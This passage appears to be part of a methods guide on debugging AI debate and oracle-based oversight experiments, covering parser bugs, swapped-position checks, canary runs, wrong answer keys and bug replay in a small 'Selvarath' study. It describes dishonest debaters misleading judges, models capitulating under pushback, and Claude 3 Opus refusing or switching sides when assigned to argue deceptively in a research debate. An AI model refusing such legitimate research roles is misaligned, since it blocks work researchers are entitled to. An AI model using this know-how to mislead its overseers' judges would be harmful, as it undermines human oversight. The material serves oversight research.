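Counting verdicts takes just as little effort. For each arm, the researcher tabulates how often the code recorded each answer, how many replies it couldn't parse and how many are missing. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a first run with 190 verdicts of "correct", ten of "retracted" and none of "incorrect". This gave a small model perfect initial accuracy on trivia questions, although the researchers had read transcripts in which it was wrong. The parser searched for "correct" before "incorrect", and found it inside "incorrect" every time. Because the researchers had stored the transcripts, they could fix the parser and regrade them in minutes.

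It helps to list beforehand the outcomes that should occur. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* reports that the oracle in the Selvarath pilot was told to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". Counting the answers in the judge's prompts would have shown that one of the three was missing. When two arms should contain the same questions, the code should compare question identifiers, because matching totals are weaker evidence. *Retrieved but not ranked* nearly reported that two sets were the same because each had 146 members, but the members were different.

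Balanced counts can still hide a bug. If a parser misreads as many A's as B's, the totals barely change.

### Swapped positions and other mechanical checks

A mechanical check is a test that code can run on an item without judging the item's meaning. Software engineers call this a test oracle. Many programs have no simple test for whether a given output is correct. A debate harness is one of them, because code cannot check whether a judge weighed the arguments well. Metamorphic testing, a technique from the 1990s, avoids this problem. The tester changes the input in a known way and checks that the output changes as it should, without needing to know the correct output for either input.

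Swapping the two answers is a test of this kind. If the right answer moves from A to B and the judge follows it, the recorded verdict should change letter and the score should stay the same. With a real judge, a change in score could come from the judge's preference for one position or from an error in the harness. Scripted judges can tell these apart:

- A script that always picks the right answer by its wording should score 100% in both orders.
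- A script that always replies "A" should score 100% when the right answer comes first, 0% when it comes second, and 50% over a balanced set.

Any other result from these scripts means the harness has an error, because neither script has a preference that could explain it. The test needs no model calls. It will not reveal a fault that affects both positions equally, such as a truncated speech. The researcher must also confirm that the main run performed the swap.

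Other relations are easy to add. Changing a debater's private notes should not change the judge's prompt. If the protocol says that a judge with a query budget of zero gets an ordinary debate, that judge's prompt should match the ordinary debate prompt character for character.

Ballı tested his own mechanical check on wrong answers that a program had made by altering right ones. He had a script change the first number in each of 50 Turkish sentences, but deliberately made it skip the change at random, which it did in 20 of them. Comparing each sentence with its original caught all 20 faults and passed the other 30.

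The test was easy because comparing two strings detects exactly the kind of fault that was injected. A script that changed "12" to "12.0" would have passed, even though the answer was still right. Ballı acknowledges that he tried only one type of fault. He also notes that wrong answers made by rule can be unnatural, which matters in a debate because a debater has to argue for them. But the extra work of checking model-written answers is a drawback of using them.

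### Arms with a known result and injected faults

Another way to test the whole path from question to score is to include an arm whose result is predictable. The most useful such arm lets the judge read the source text. If the questions are clear and the answer key is right, that judge should make almost no mistakes. Jack Maiorino reports on the funding platform Manifund that in the last phase of his Selvarath study, judges with only the source document were wrong 0.59% of the time, compared with 4.34% for judges who saw the debate and had no queries.

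That low figure is good evidence that the key, the parser and the scoring worked in that arm, but it isn't evidence about code that only the debate or oracle arms run. Judges who saw both the document and the debate were wrong 2.41% of the time. Either a persuasive dishonest debater or a fault in the debate code could explain the increase.

An arm that gives the judge very little information is also a useful check. Kenton and colleagues included judges who answered with no help from a debater. A judge who sees only the question and two options should do about as well as its general knowledge allows, so very high accuracy suggests that something in the prompt reveals the answer. The expected accuracy is less certain here because the judge may remember the text from training.

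A reduced arm can also change how researchers read a result even when the code has no bug. Elasky and Nakasako found that judges who saw only the debaters' answers, without the arguments, did as well as or better than judges in both debate and consultancy. A study without that arm could have reported whether debate or consultancy was better and missed that the transcript wasn't helping the judges.

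After using known results to test whether the harness works on good data, the researcher can use fault injection to test whether the checks would catch bad data. The researcher copies some clean logs, damages the copies in ways that could plausibly happen, and runs every check on them. For example, the code might cut off 5% of the speeches in one arm, reverse the answer key on ten questions, or change some "not addressed" replies to "no". If a check flags 18 of 20 damaged items, the researcher has measured a 90% detection rate instead of assuming that the check works.

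The detection rate for injected faults may not carry over to natural ones. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested model judges on a simulated support desk. One set-up flagged 44 of 50 cases in which the researchers had made the agent stop early, but only 6 of 13 problem episodes that the agent had produced by itself. That second sample is small, but a lower rate on natural faults is unsurprising because people inject the faults they have already thought of. Bugs from the project's own history are a better source of faults to inject.

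### The canary run

A canary run is a small trial that uses the real models, prompts and settings, and must pass all of the checks above before the main run starts. Researchers should set the pass marks, or gates, before anyone sees the output, because it is tempting to excuse a strange result when the expensive run is ready to start.

Maiorino's plan for the second phase of the Selvarath study, also posted on Manifund, called for a canary using questions excluded from the main analysis. The researchers would check for unreadable verdicts, position bias, unreliable model providers and missing files. They would also check whether the run could resume after an interruption and whether recorded costs matched the bills. Failing any of these checks would stop the experiment before the main spending. The missing swap of sides was exposed by the next phase's canary, after the second phase was complete.

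A canary can also fail when the code is fine. In the final phase, judges without queries were wrong on fewer than 10% of the canary questions, which triggered a stopping rule because there were too few errors for the expected effect to show. Two rounds of harder questions didn't help, because the remaining errors came from ambiguous questions. The researchers then gave the dishonest side a stronger debater than the honest side, and disclosed that they had continued after the stopping rule was triggered. Without the canary, they would have discovered the low error rate in the main run, which cost $3,246.

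A canary is a sample, so the reading formula applies to it. A canary of forty-four items per arm will probably include a fault that affects one item in ten, but may well miss one that affects one in a hundred. It also can't show faults that appear only in the full run, such as a provider changing its model in the third week, so the counts and length checks should run again on the complete data before anyone calculates the main result.

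### Auditing the code against the protocol

These checks all rely on data, so they can miss a bug that leaves the data plausible. The remaining option is to go through the protocol line by line and find the code that carries out each step. Someone who didn't write the code should do this, because the author tends to see what the code was meant to do. Such an audit found the two oracle bugs in the Selvarath pilot, and a code review found the errors behind a paper on language models that learn to mislead human evaluators.

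A language model can make a first pass at finding bugs, and two studies from 2026 measure how well. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real mismatches between research papers and their code from public bug reports and attempts to reproduce published work, then gave 22 models a paper and its code and asked for a list of mismatches. The best models found 46.7%. Models did worst when the paper omitted something the code did, when the input was long, and when the paper was probably not in their training data; the last two conditions apply to most new experiments.

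Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dude*, got better results on the same collection with a newer model, GPT-5.4. Working alone, it found 58.7% of the mismatches, and 91.5% of its reports were genuine. Liu and colleagues argue that a single model tends to start from the paper's claims and look for matching code, so it overlooks code that the paper never mentions. When several copies also worked from the code to the paper, they found 75% of the mismatches, but the share of their reports that were genuine fell to about 74%.

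An audit of a debate harness should check that the code implements every step in the protocol, such as a swap of sides. It should also check that the protocol describes every step in the code, such as a default answer for replies the parser can't read.

These percentages are only a rough guide to oversight experiments. The collection contains mismatches that somebody had already noticed, which may be easier to find than average. Baumgärtner and Gurevych also left out bugs unrelated to anything the paper describes, and model judges did much of the scoring. But a written protocol usually gives more detail than a paper, which may help the auditor, and newer models may do better. On these figures, a mismatch that a model reports is well worth an hour of checking, but a report of no mismatches is weak evidence that the code is right.

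## Telling a bug from a design flaw, a wrong label or a real weakness

When a result looks suspicious, researchers have to work out what caused it, because the remedies differ. Fixing the code won't correct a wrong answer key, and neither repair will help if the dishonest debater never seriously tried to deceive anyone. Four questions are enough to identify the cause in most cases.

| Question | Evidence that settles it | Remedy if the answer is yes |
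|---|---|---|
| Did the code depart from the protocol? (bug) | The written protocol, compared with the code and the stored prompts and replies | Repair the code, then judge the transcripts again or rerun the experiment |
| Did the protocol test something other than the claim? (design flaw) | A simpler explanation that predicts the same scores, and an arm that tests it | Add the missing arm or change the questions |
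| Was the reference answer wrong? (label error) | Regrading by someone who doesn't know the arm or the verdict | Correct or drop the item in every arm, then rescore |
| Did a model fail to play its role? (elicitation failure) | Refusals, changes of side, dishonest arguments that fool nobody | Change the model, prompt or training, then generate new debates |

If the answer to all four is no, the judge may really be bad at the task.

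It makes sense to ask about bugs first, because the evidence on the other questions comes largely from logs, which a bug can make wrong. For example, the first write-up of the Selvarath pilot wrongly described a miscoded oracle reply as a feature of the design. Finding one problem doesn't rule out another, so the remaining questions are still worth asking after a yes. Checking for bugs also requires a written protocol, because if nobody decided how to handle a reply without a verdict, no way of handling it can count as a departure from the plan.

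### When the protocol tests something else

An experiment can run exactly as planned and still measure the wrong thing. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. This looked like evidence that people can oversee a model by questioning it. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the transcripts and proposes that part of the gain came from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer on the rest.

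An invented example shows why this would work. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest, scoring 47.5%. A model gets 60% right, and does equally well on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. Together they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%, although nobody has checked anything the model wrote. If the model improves to 95%, the pair scores 96.5%, so the person adds only 1.5 points to the model's score, and they add nothing once the model knows everything they know.

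Bowman and colleagues had used questions from MMLU and QuALITY. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, Recchia and colleagues found that people who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest among people who sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. On QuALITY, where people had five minutes and a story too long to read in that time, the number of messages made no detectable difference to accuracy. That fits the explanation, since hardly anyone could have known those answers already.

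This evidence is only correlational. A hard question can lead to both a long conversation and a wrong answer, so the MMLU pattern could appear even if questioning the model helped. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the simple strategy probably contributed.

They also ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four difficult two-option questions after talking to GPT-3.5. Half of them also saw model-written arguments for both answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only talked to it scored 69%, which was significantly worse, and people who also saw the arguments scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model.

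In the main experiment, people had more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question they gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half also received six research suggestions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

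The group with suggestions got 73% right and the group without got 74% (p = 0.19). GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so accepting them all would have done at least as well as researching each question for 20 minutes. The experiment had a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about four questions in 48, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The suggestions were also mediocre, since experts thought that only 39% of those for questions GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that these results are little evidence about better protocols, such as debates with several rounds.

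One finding does look like a real weakness in the judges. After doing their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. The research was still of some use, because their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong.

A study can fix this kind of design flaw by adding another baseline. One option is the score a judge would get by always accepting the model's answer, which is trivial to calculate. Another is open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for whichever answer it thinks is right. If the model is good, an open consultant is usually right, so it is harder to beat than the consultants in Kenton and colleagues' comparison, who were assigned an answer at random.

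### Recording what judges believed beforehand

A judge who already knew the answer looks the same in the final data as one who learned it from the debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) therefore asked every judge for an answer and a confidence rating both before and after the debate. The questions were about obscure scientific and technological developments. Within each condition, about half of the judges started with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Each person judged only one debate, so nothing could carry over from an earlier one.

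Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). With a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. Comparing each judge's final answer with their earlier one controls for what they already knew, and balancing judges' initial beliefs across arms keeps one arm from getting far more misinformed judges than another.

The comparison also depends heavily on the judges' earlier answers. The figures fit 53 right final answers out of 92 after debates and 39 out of 80 after consultancies. An ordinary test on the final answers alone gives p of about 0.25, so a study that recorded only those would have found no clear difference between the two methods. The debate judges started ten points lower than the consultancy judges and rose by 16. Some of that rise may have come without the debates, because a group that starts below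 50% partly through bad luck would probably drift back up if asked again. The consultancy judges also answered twice, but they started near 50% and had no bad luck to recover from. Adding an arm in which judges answer the question twice with nothing in between would measure this drift.

Results for model judges were mixed. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before debates and 79% after them (p = 0.07), while GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90% (p = 0.04). Without the pre-debate measurement, 79% would look like a respectable score for debate. Carro and colleagues also tried giving models a true or false belief through their instructions. Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy barely changed, from 52% to 51%, but it rose from 91% to 93% for judges given the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% for those given the false one. The second group's results are hard to interpret because a model told to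 hold a false belief may be following its instructions when it ignores good arguments.

### When the answer key is wrong

In February 2026 Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. The most striking failure was on BigCodeBench+, a set of programming tasks with automated tests. When both debaters had written programs that failed the tests, the judge was right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after consultancies. Elasky and Nakasako concluded that judges believed plausible arguments too readily, and that debate gave them more such arguments.

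By May, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had instead traced the judges' high rate of wrong endorsements to faulty tests and unclear task descriptions (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026). One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both the first and the last. From 1 to 10 January that is ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten and the judge accepted them, so the scoring counted a sensible verdict as an error.

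Their audit of all 1,140 tasks in the original BigCodeBench flagged problems in 57% of them. The exact share is uncertain because models did most of the flagging, and the team checked them against a stronger model on only five transcripts. But the tests were clearly bad, since the audit independently found nine of ten bugs that users had reported publicly, and the team accepted a new test only if the benchmark's own solution passed it.

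It is less clear whether bad tests explain why debate did *worse than consultancy*. Elasky and colleagues argue that debate suffers more because a critic gains by pointing at a faulty test. But this pushes the judge to reject a program that the faulty test also counts as wrong, so the judge's score would go up. The score falls when a debater successfully defends a valid program that the test rejects. The February post also attributes the worst figures to the partly repaired tests, while the May paper attributes them to the original ones. Rescoring the February verdicts with the final tests would show how much of the failure was label error.

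Anyone who regrades an answer key should check a sample of all the items, including those where the judge was marked correct. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of 1,000 two-option questions and the key is wrong on 50. The judge will disagree with about 40 of the bad keys and agree with about 10, which gives a reported error of 23%. Correcting the key only where the judge was marked wrong lowers the reported error to 19%, while correcting all 50 bad keys gives the true 20%.

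Even a correct answer key can be a poor measure of whether the judge and critic did their jobs. In a trial debate on mathematics, the proposer reached the right number through a step it hadn't proved, and the critic accepted the step without checking it. Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of the May paper for this reason.

### Why the February and May results differ

The May paper reports that debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no clear difference in the other two. In June the team rewrote their post *When does debate help a weak judge?* to include mathematics after all, with improved labels for one of the three datasets, and reported further gains. It is unclear whether the better labels explain the reversal, because nearly everything else had changed too.

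| | February | May and June |
|---|---|---|
| Debater and judge | GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano; Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B | Opus 4.6 and 4.5; Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash; Qwen3.5-122B and 35B; Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B; gpt-oss-120B and 20B |
| Tasks | BigCodeBench+ and ARC-AGI puzzles | CodeContests+ and the harder ARC-AGI-2; mathematics in June |
| Format | Two proposers, or a proposer and a critic | A proposer and a critic |
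| Measure | Share of verdicts that were right | Macro-F1 |

The team had dropped every task set from February. It dropped BigCodeBench, APPS and OMNI-Math because of bad labels, and ARC-AGI and three other datasets because the models had become too good at them.

Wrong labels can't fully explain debate's poor results, because debate also did badly on most of the February ARC-AGI comparisons. Those puzzles have an exact solution, so faulty program tests didn't affect the results. With a single GPT-5-mini proposer and no selection among draft speeches, for example, the judge was right 73% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies.

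The new measure, macro-F1, also affects how large debate's advantage appears. F1 combines the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that were right with the share of correct solutions it accepted. Macro-F1 averages this with the same figure for incorrect solutions. A judge that accepts everything when 61% of solutions are right has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38. A commenter on the post objected that the measure favours any judge with more balanced verdicts, even one that guesses. In reply, the team calculated that random guessing at the judges' actual acceptance rates would give debate an advantage of about one point in the largest Qwen pairing, where they had measured 14. Debate's advantage there was 7.6 points by plain accuracy, so the choice of measure nearly doubled the apparent gain but doesn't account for all of it.

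Judge ability is a plausible cause. Qwen3-4B, the only judge used in both periods, showed no clear benefit from debate in either. But better judges don't always gain more. When Qwen3.5-122B judged the May programming debates instead of Qwen3.5-35B, debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge needed less help. Debate may help only judges that can check a criticism but would not have found the fault alone.

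Researchers would have to change one thing at a time to separate these causes, for instance by running February's models on May's tasks with the same format and measure. Without that, the only safe conclusion is that debate helped under the later conditions and mostly didn't under the earlier ones.

Even the later gains depend on the baseline. For gpt-oss on mathematics, debate scored 0.746, a gain over consultancy's 0.682. But a judge that saw only the solution, with no arguments, scored 0.750. Much of debate's advantage over consultancy there probably comes from consultancy's one-sided defence lowering the judge's score.

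### When a model won't play its role

Debate experiments need a dishonest side that can deceive the judge. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a 2024 project that never had one. People with no programming experience had to decide which of two outputs a short program would produce, with help from a debate or a consultant. Two pilots each had five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies. In the first, with GPT-4-Turbo, judges were right in eight debates and all ten consultancies. In the second, with Claude 3 Opus and harder programs, they were right in eight debates and nine consultancies.

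Debate did slightly worse than consultancy both times, but with ten cases per arm, even a gap of eight against ten could easily be chance. A more basic problem, seen in the transcripts, is that the models were bad at lying. One consultant had to argue that the sentence "Hello world" starts with the word "I", and appealed to an "abstract" logic within the program. One debater argued for its opponent's answer. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the prompt suggested misleading anyone, and on easy questions it often refused or changed sides even when the prompt didn't suggest this. Harder questions reduced the refusals, but the honest side also made more mistakes on them.

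The postmortem's author doesn't treat this as evidence against debate. The team had included consultancy partly to test the setting, reasoning that if dishonest consultants couldn't fool non-programmers, the experiment didn't resemble supervising a far more capable system. That reasoning is sound, but a team that keeps changing the questions until consultancy does badly also makes debate more likely to look good beside it. It would be safer to test whether the dishonest model is persuasive on separate questions, with a pass mark set in advance, and then leave the setting alone.

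The author suggests fine-tuning a model for the role or using one that hasn't been trained against deception. Carro and colleagues took a less demanding approach. Models trained to be truthful tend to drift towards agreement, so they required each debater to keep its arguments consistent with a broader true or false position on the topic. This targets one symptom, debaters switching sides, but a debater can stay consistent and still argue weakly.

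### When the weakness is real

After ruling out the other explanations, researchers still need positive evidence of a weakness. The best evidence is a transcript in which the judge had the right information and misused it, together with a pattern that persists when the prompt changes.

The gpt-oss pairing in the May paper comes close. In one debate, the critic correctly pointed out that the proposer's program would fail when the input was zero. The judge replied with a table that listed a special rule for zero, which the program didn't have, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. In the programming debates that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. This pairing gained nothing from debate under either of two judge prompts.

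A single model, Claude Opus, decided what counted as checking, and no human verified a sample of its decisions. The drop is large enough that grading errors are unlikely to explain all of it. But it was found in one small judge on one kind of task, and the Qwen3.5-35B judge checked at nearly the same rate with or without a critic.

### Borderline cases

Some problems don't fit under one heading. In another of the programming debates, the proposer and the critic both correctly said that a program worked, and it passed all ten tests. The Qwen3.5-35B judge rejected it, claiming that the program would damage a list by writing to position −1, although the line just before that step rules out this case.

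The judge's prompt had contained four instructions: to work through an example, to treat the proposer's defence as biased, to find a specific input that breaks the program before rejecting it, and to lean towards acceptance when in doubt. Elasky and colleagues noticed several invented faults like this one and suspected that requiring a failing input encouraged them. They removed all four instructions and had the judge decide the same debates and consultancies again.

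Contrary to expectations, the shorter prompt hardly changed debate scores, which went from 0.833 to 0.847, but raised consultancy scores from 0.692 to 0.774. Debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. The old prompt had inflated this advantage by making the judge worse at consultancy. With the gpt-oss judge, the shorter prompt lowered every score, and the share of debate verdicts that the code could read fell from over 99% to 87%.

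The old prompt could reasonably be called a bug. Its effect was unintended and much larger in one arm than the other, and the team measured it as one would measure the effect of a coding error, by changing one component and judging the stored transcripts again. Whether the fault was in the code or in the wording of the prompt matters little to a reader deciding whether to trust the 14 points.

The case against calling the prompt a bug is stronger. The code followed the protocol, sending the judge exactly the text the team had chosen. There is also no correct prompt to restore, since the shorter one helped one judge and hurt another. If every prompt with an unwelcome effect counts as a bug, researchers can keep "fixing" prompts until they like the result. If the prompt is a design choice, they have to report both figures. Elasky and colleagues do this and take 7.3 points as the more robust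 estimate, although they tried only two of the many prompts they could have written.

The unreadable gpt-oss verdicts are closer to a bug, even though a prompt change triggered them, because any version of the protocol requires the code to record the judge's decision. Somebody should read those replies before comparing the two prompts, since only replies that contain no verdict are evidence against the shorter prompt.

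## Replaying a bug to measure its share of an effect

Elasky and colleagues measured how much a judge's prompt mattered by changing it and rejudging the same debates. Researchers can measure the effect of a coding error the same way, by judging the stored debates once with repaired code and once with the bug put back, then comparing the results. This is bug replay. The main example is the Selvarath study of 2026, a small project by Jack Maiorino and a collaborator. Its replay results come from short progress updates on Manifund rather than a reviewed paper.

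### The pilot

Maiorino's collaborator wanted to know how well a judge does when it can check only a few of the debaters' factual claims. He had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, and produced 106 questions about them. Because the continents were fictional, no judge could know the answers from its training. Each question had a right answer and a plausible wrong one, and required combining several facts. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a state's economy relative to its rival's.

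Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. They debated each question three times, which gave 318 transcripts. One judge was the same 70B model and the other was an 8B Llama 3 model. The judges saw the transcript but not the description. Before deciding, they could ask the oracle, a copy of the 70B model that had the description, whether the description supported a particular assertion. The query budget was 0, 1, 2 or 5, and the 70B judge also got a budget of 20 on a subset of 39 debates.

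| Query budget | Judge error, 70B | Judge error, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 (39 debates) | 0.0% | – |

Oddly, both judges did better with no queries than with one, two or five. The 70B judge made 6 mistakes in 318 debates without queries and 30 with two. Its error then fell as the query budget grew, which suggested that checking hurts in small amounts but helps in large ones.

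To explain this, the collaborator read the debates that a judge got right without queries and wrong with them, and found two patterns. In some, the judge asked about a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater, the oracle answered that it was false, and the judge ruled against the honest debater. This accounted for about 60% of the 70B judge's new mistakes. In others, the judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and took the oracle's confirmation as support for the whole dishonest case. This accounted for about 80% of the 8B judge's new mistakes.

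A footnote gave an example of a true statement that the oracle seemed to deny. The judge had asked whether the text stated that a body called the Directorate paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't say whether it was disputed, so the reply should have been "not addressed", but the log showed "NO". The collaborator attributed this to the oracle's design and suggested building a better one. That was a reasonable guess, because "no" is also the literal answer to whether the text states that the payment was undisputed.

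### Two bugs in the oracle channel

The team audited the pilot's code before spending a $10,000 grant on a larger version. Manifund reports that the harness had recoded every "NOT ADDRESSED" reply as "NO" and had garbled nearly all the queries it sent to the oracle. The team retracted the pilot's conclusions about mechanism because the collaborator had reached them by reading exchanges that these bugs had corrupted.

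The miscoding turns a lack of evidence into evidence against a claim. This could hurt either debater, depending on whose claims the judge asks about. But the 70B judge was already right in 98% of debates without queries, so false answers could overturn far more right verdicts than wrong ones.

The effect of the garbling is harder to guess. Some queries must have stayed intelligible, because the oracle still confirmed some statements. But if a claim is unintelligible, the oracle will probably reply "not addressed", which the miscoding then turns into "no". As an invented example, suppose the oracle replies "not addressed" to 20% of intact queries and 60% of garbled ones. The judge would then get a false "no" after 20% of its queries with miscoding alone, and after 60% with both bugs. Garbling alone would produce no false answers, but the judge would learn less.

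The audit showed that the oracle channel was badly broken, but not how much of the measured effect this caused, because a bug that touches almost every query might still change few verdicts.

### Judging the same debates again

The team rebuilt the harness and had judges decide the same 318 debates again under six arms, including a clean harness, a faithful replay of the bugs and a placebo oracle. The run took 11,330 judgments and cost $182.16, about 1.6 cents per judgment.

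The team fixed its decision criteria before it had any clean data and wrote down what it would do in each case. If the effect survived with the clean harness, the team would run the larger study. If the placebo explained the effect, the team would study what extra deliberation does to judges. If the effect collapsed, the team would publish that, along with a breakdown of what each bug had contributed. Committing in advance matters more than usual in a replay, because the researchers have a stake in their original result and make many small choices about what counts as a faithful repair.

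Reusing the transcripts isolates the judging stage. The same debaters can produce a strong dishonest case on one run and a weak one on the next, so if the clean arm had used new debates, error might have dropped because of weaker dishonest speeches. When every arm uses the same speeches, a difference between arms has to arise later, in the queries, the oracle's replies, the judge's reasoning or the code that reads the verdict. Chance can still produce a difference, but it has less effect because the speeches don't vary between arms.

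A judge with several queries can choose each one based on the last reply, so a false "no" may also change what it asks afterwards. Comparing the arms therefore measures the total effect of the bugs, including any changes to later queries. To measure only the direct effect of a false reply, researchers could reuse the queries from the old logs and correct only the answers.

Re-judging also does not fix any fault in the debates themselves. For instance, the pilot's debaters knew their opponents' cases in advance, and every arm had this flaw.

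Different pairs of arms measure different things:

| Comparison of judge error | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Clean oracle minus no queries | The effect of the oracle as designed |
| Bug replay minus clean oracle | The effect of the bugs |
| Placebo minus no queries | The effect of extra turns without information |
| Clean oracle minus placebo | The effect of the oracle's actual answers |
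| Bug replay minus the original run | Whatever else changed between the two runs |

The Selvarath team reran the bugs instead of relying on the original result because more than the oracle channel had changed between the original and clean runs. The team had also rebuilt the harness and fixed some judging bugs. The judges' replies contain some randomness, so they would have differed anyway, and the providers may have updated the models. The replay arm shares all of these changes with the clean arm and differs from it only in the replayed bugs.

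There is also a statistical reason to run a replay arm. The team followed up on the pilot because its effect was large, and large effects from small samples tend to shrink when repeated, even with identical code. If the team had only compared the clean result with the pilot's, it would have attributed this shrinkage to the repair. The same shrinkage affects both the replay arm and the clean arm, so the difference between them doesn't include it.

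This depends on restoring the bug accurately. The garbling is difficult to restore because it has to damage the queries in the same way the old code did. One test is to run the logged pilot queries through the replay code and compare the output, character for character, with what was sent in the pilot. The replay's error rates should then be close to the pilot's, allowing for chance. If the effect was seven points in the pilot but is only four in the replay, something other than the restored bugs probably contributed to the original effect.

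Researchers can replay a bug only if they kept their transcripts separate from the verdicts. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, stored transcripts meant that each correction required only "a re-grade, never a re-generation". Ballı's log of model calls lets others recompute his published numbers for free, but a new arm still needs new calls because the log only contains replies to prompts that were already sent.

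### Which effect was 7.2 points

Manifund reports the pilot's headline effect as a rise of 7.2 points in judge error (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 10.2) from "a small oracle budget". This figure is almost certainly for the 70B judge alone, averaged over budgets of one and two queries. In the pilot's table, that judge was wrong 1.9% of the time without queries and 9.1% of the time averaged over those two budgets, a difference of 7.2 points. The same calculation gives 5.2 points for the 8B judge and 6.2 for both judges together.

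This changes what the number measures. The pilot was meant to study weak judges overseeing stronger debaters, but the 70B judge was the same model as the debaters, without the description of the world.

It also means the baseline depends on six mistakes. If the judge had happened to make nine, the headline effect would have been 6.3 points.

### What the replay found

With the bugs fixed, a few oracle queries still raised judge error by 3.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.9), and the placebo turns raised it by 1.6 points. Subtracting these figures divides the original effect into three parts.

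| Part of the original effect | Points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gone after the repair (7.2 − 3.4) | 3.8 | 53% |
| Also produced by placebo turns | 1.6 | 22% |
| Remaining after both (3.4 − 1.6) | 1.8 | 25% |

The 3.8 points come from comparing two runs made at different times, which is the comparison a replay arm is meant to replace. Maiorino reports that the replay also put the contribution of the two oracle bugs at "roughly half", so the two methods agree. The share may also fit what the collaborator saw in the transcripts, where about 60% of the 70B judge's new mistakes followed a false denial by the oracle. But the 60% is a share of new mistakes only, while the 7.2 points are net of the mistakes the queries corrected.

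The last 1.8 points would mean that accurate answers made the judge worse, but they are the least certain part of the effect. Manifund gives no confidence interval for the placebo effect. If it is about as noisy as the 3.4-point estimate and independent of it, the interval around 1.8 runs from about −1.5 to 5. The interval would probably be narrower if the two estimates share questions and a baseline, but the published figures are consistent with the answers doing no harm beyond that of the extra turns.

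Empty turns might increase errors because each one gives the judge another chance to change its verdict, and a judge that is nearly always right will mostly change right verdicts to wrong ones. If the judge flipped its verdict at random in only 1.7% of debates, the pilot's 1.9% error rate would rise by 1.6 points.

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* contains a much stronger version of this. After a small model answered a trivia question correctly, the researchers replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Qwen2.5-1.5B then switched to a wrong answer 49.7% of the time, and Llama-3.2-1B 37.8% of the time. When the first answer was wrong, four kinds of pushback, including this one, led to the right answer only about 13% of the time. These models are tiny and the message expresses disagreement, which a placebo oracle shouldn't do, so the percentages don't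 carry over to debate judges. But they show that a turn containing no facts about the question can change a model's answer.

It is hard to make a placebo that has no effect of its own, though. A judge that asks about a claim and gets no useful reply might trust the claim less. The placebo would then do some harm, and subtracting its effect would remove too much. Trying several wordings for the empty reply would show how much this matters.

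The drop in error at larger budgets did not reappear in the new run, and the original evidence for it was not very strong. Zero mistakes in 39 debates is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%. The 70B judge made 30 mistakes with two queries and 17 with five. An ordinary test of that difference gives p of about 0.05, without adjusting for having three debates per question or for choosing the comparison after seeing the table. The 8B judge's drop from 83 to 73 could easily be due to chance.

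The primary gate required an effect of at least 4 points. The estimate was 3.4, but its interval includes 4, and the team reported the gate as indeterminate. Another gate tested whether the bugs explained enough of the effect, and the result passed by 0.01 points. One different verdict would have moved an arm's error rate by 0.009 points even if that arm had contained all 11,330 judgments, and by several times the passing margin in an arm of realistic size. Passing this gate therefore adds no information beyond the estimate itself, and Maiorino says only that the gate "technically fired".

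The team then ran a smaller follow-up than it had first proposed, under an amendment it froze before it had the data the amendment covered. The estimated harm from small query budgets stayed between 3 and 4 points in the next two phases and fell below 1 point only in the last phase.

### The same evidence as a table

After the main replay, the team showed a judge in a fresh context the earlier judges' queries and the answers to them as a neutral table. A large share of the harm disappeared, although the evidence was the same. Maiorino suggests that part of the problem was the conversational form, the order of turns, or the judge's commitment to its own earlier questions.

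The experiment is useful because it keeps the answers fixed. If false or misleading answers had caused all of the damage, it should have been just as large when the same answers were shown in a table.

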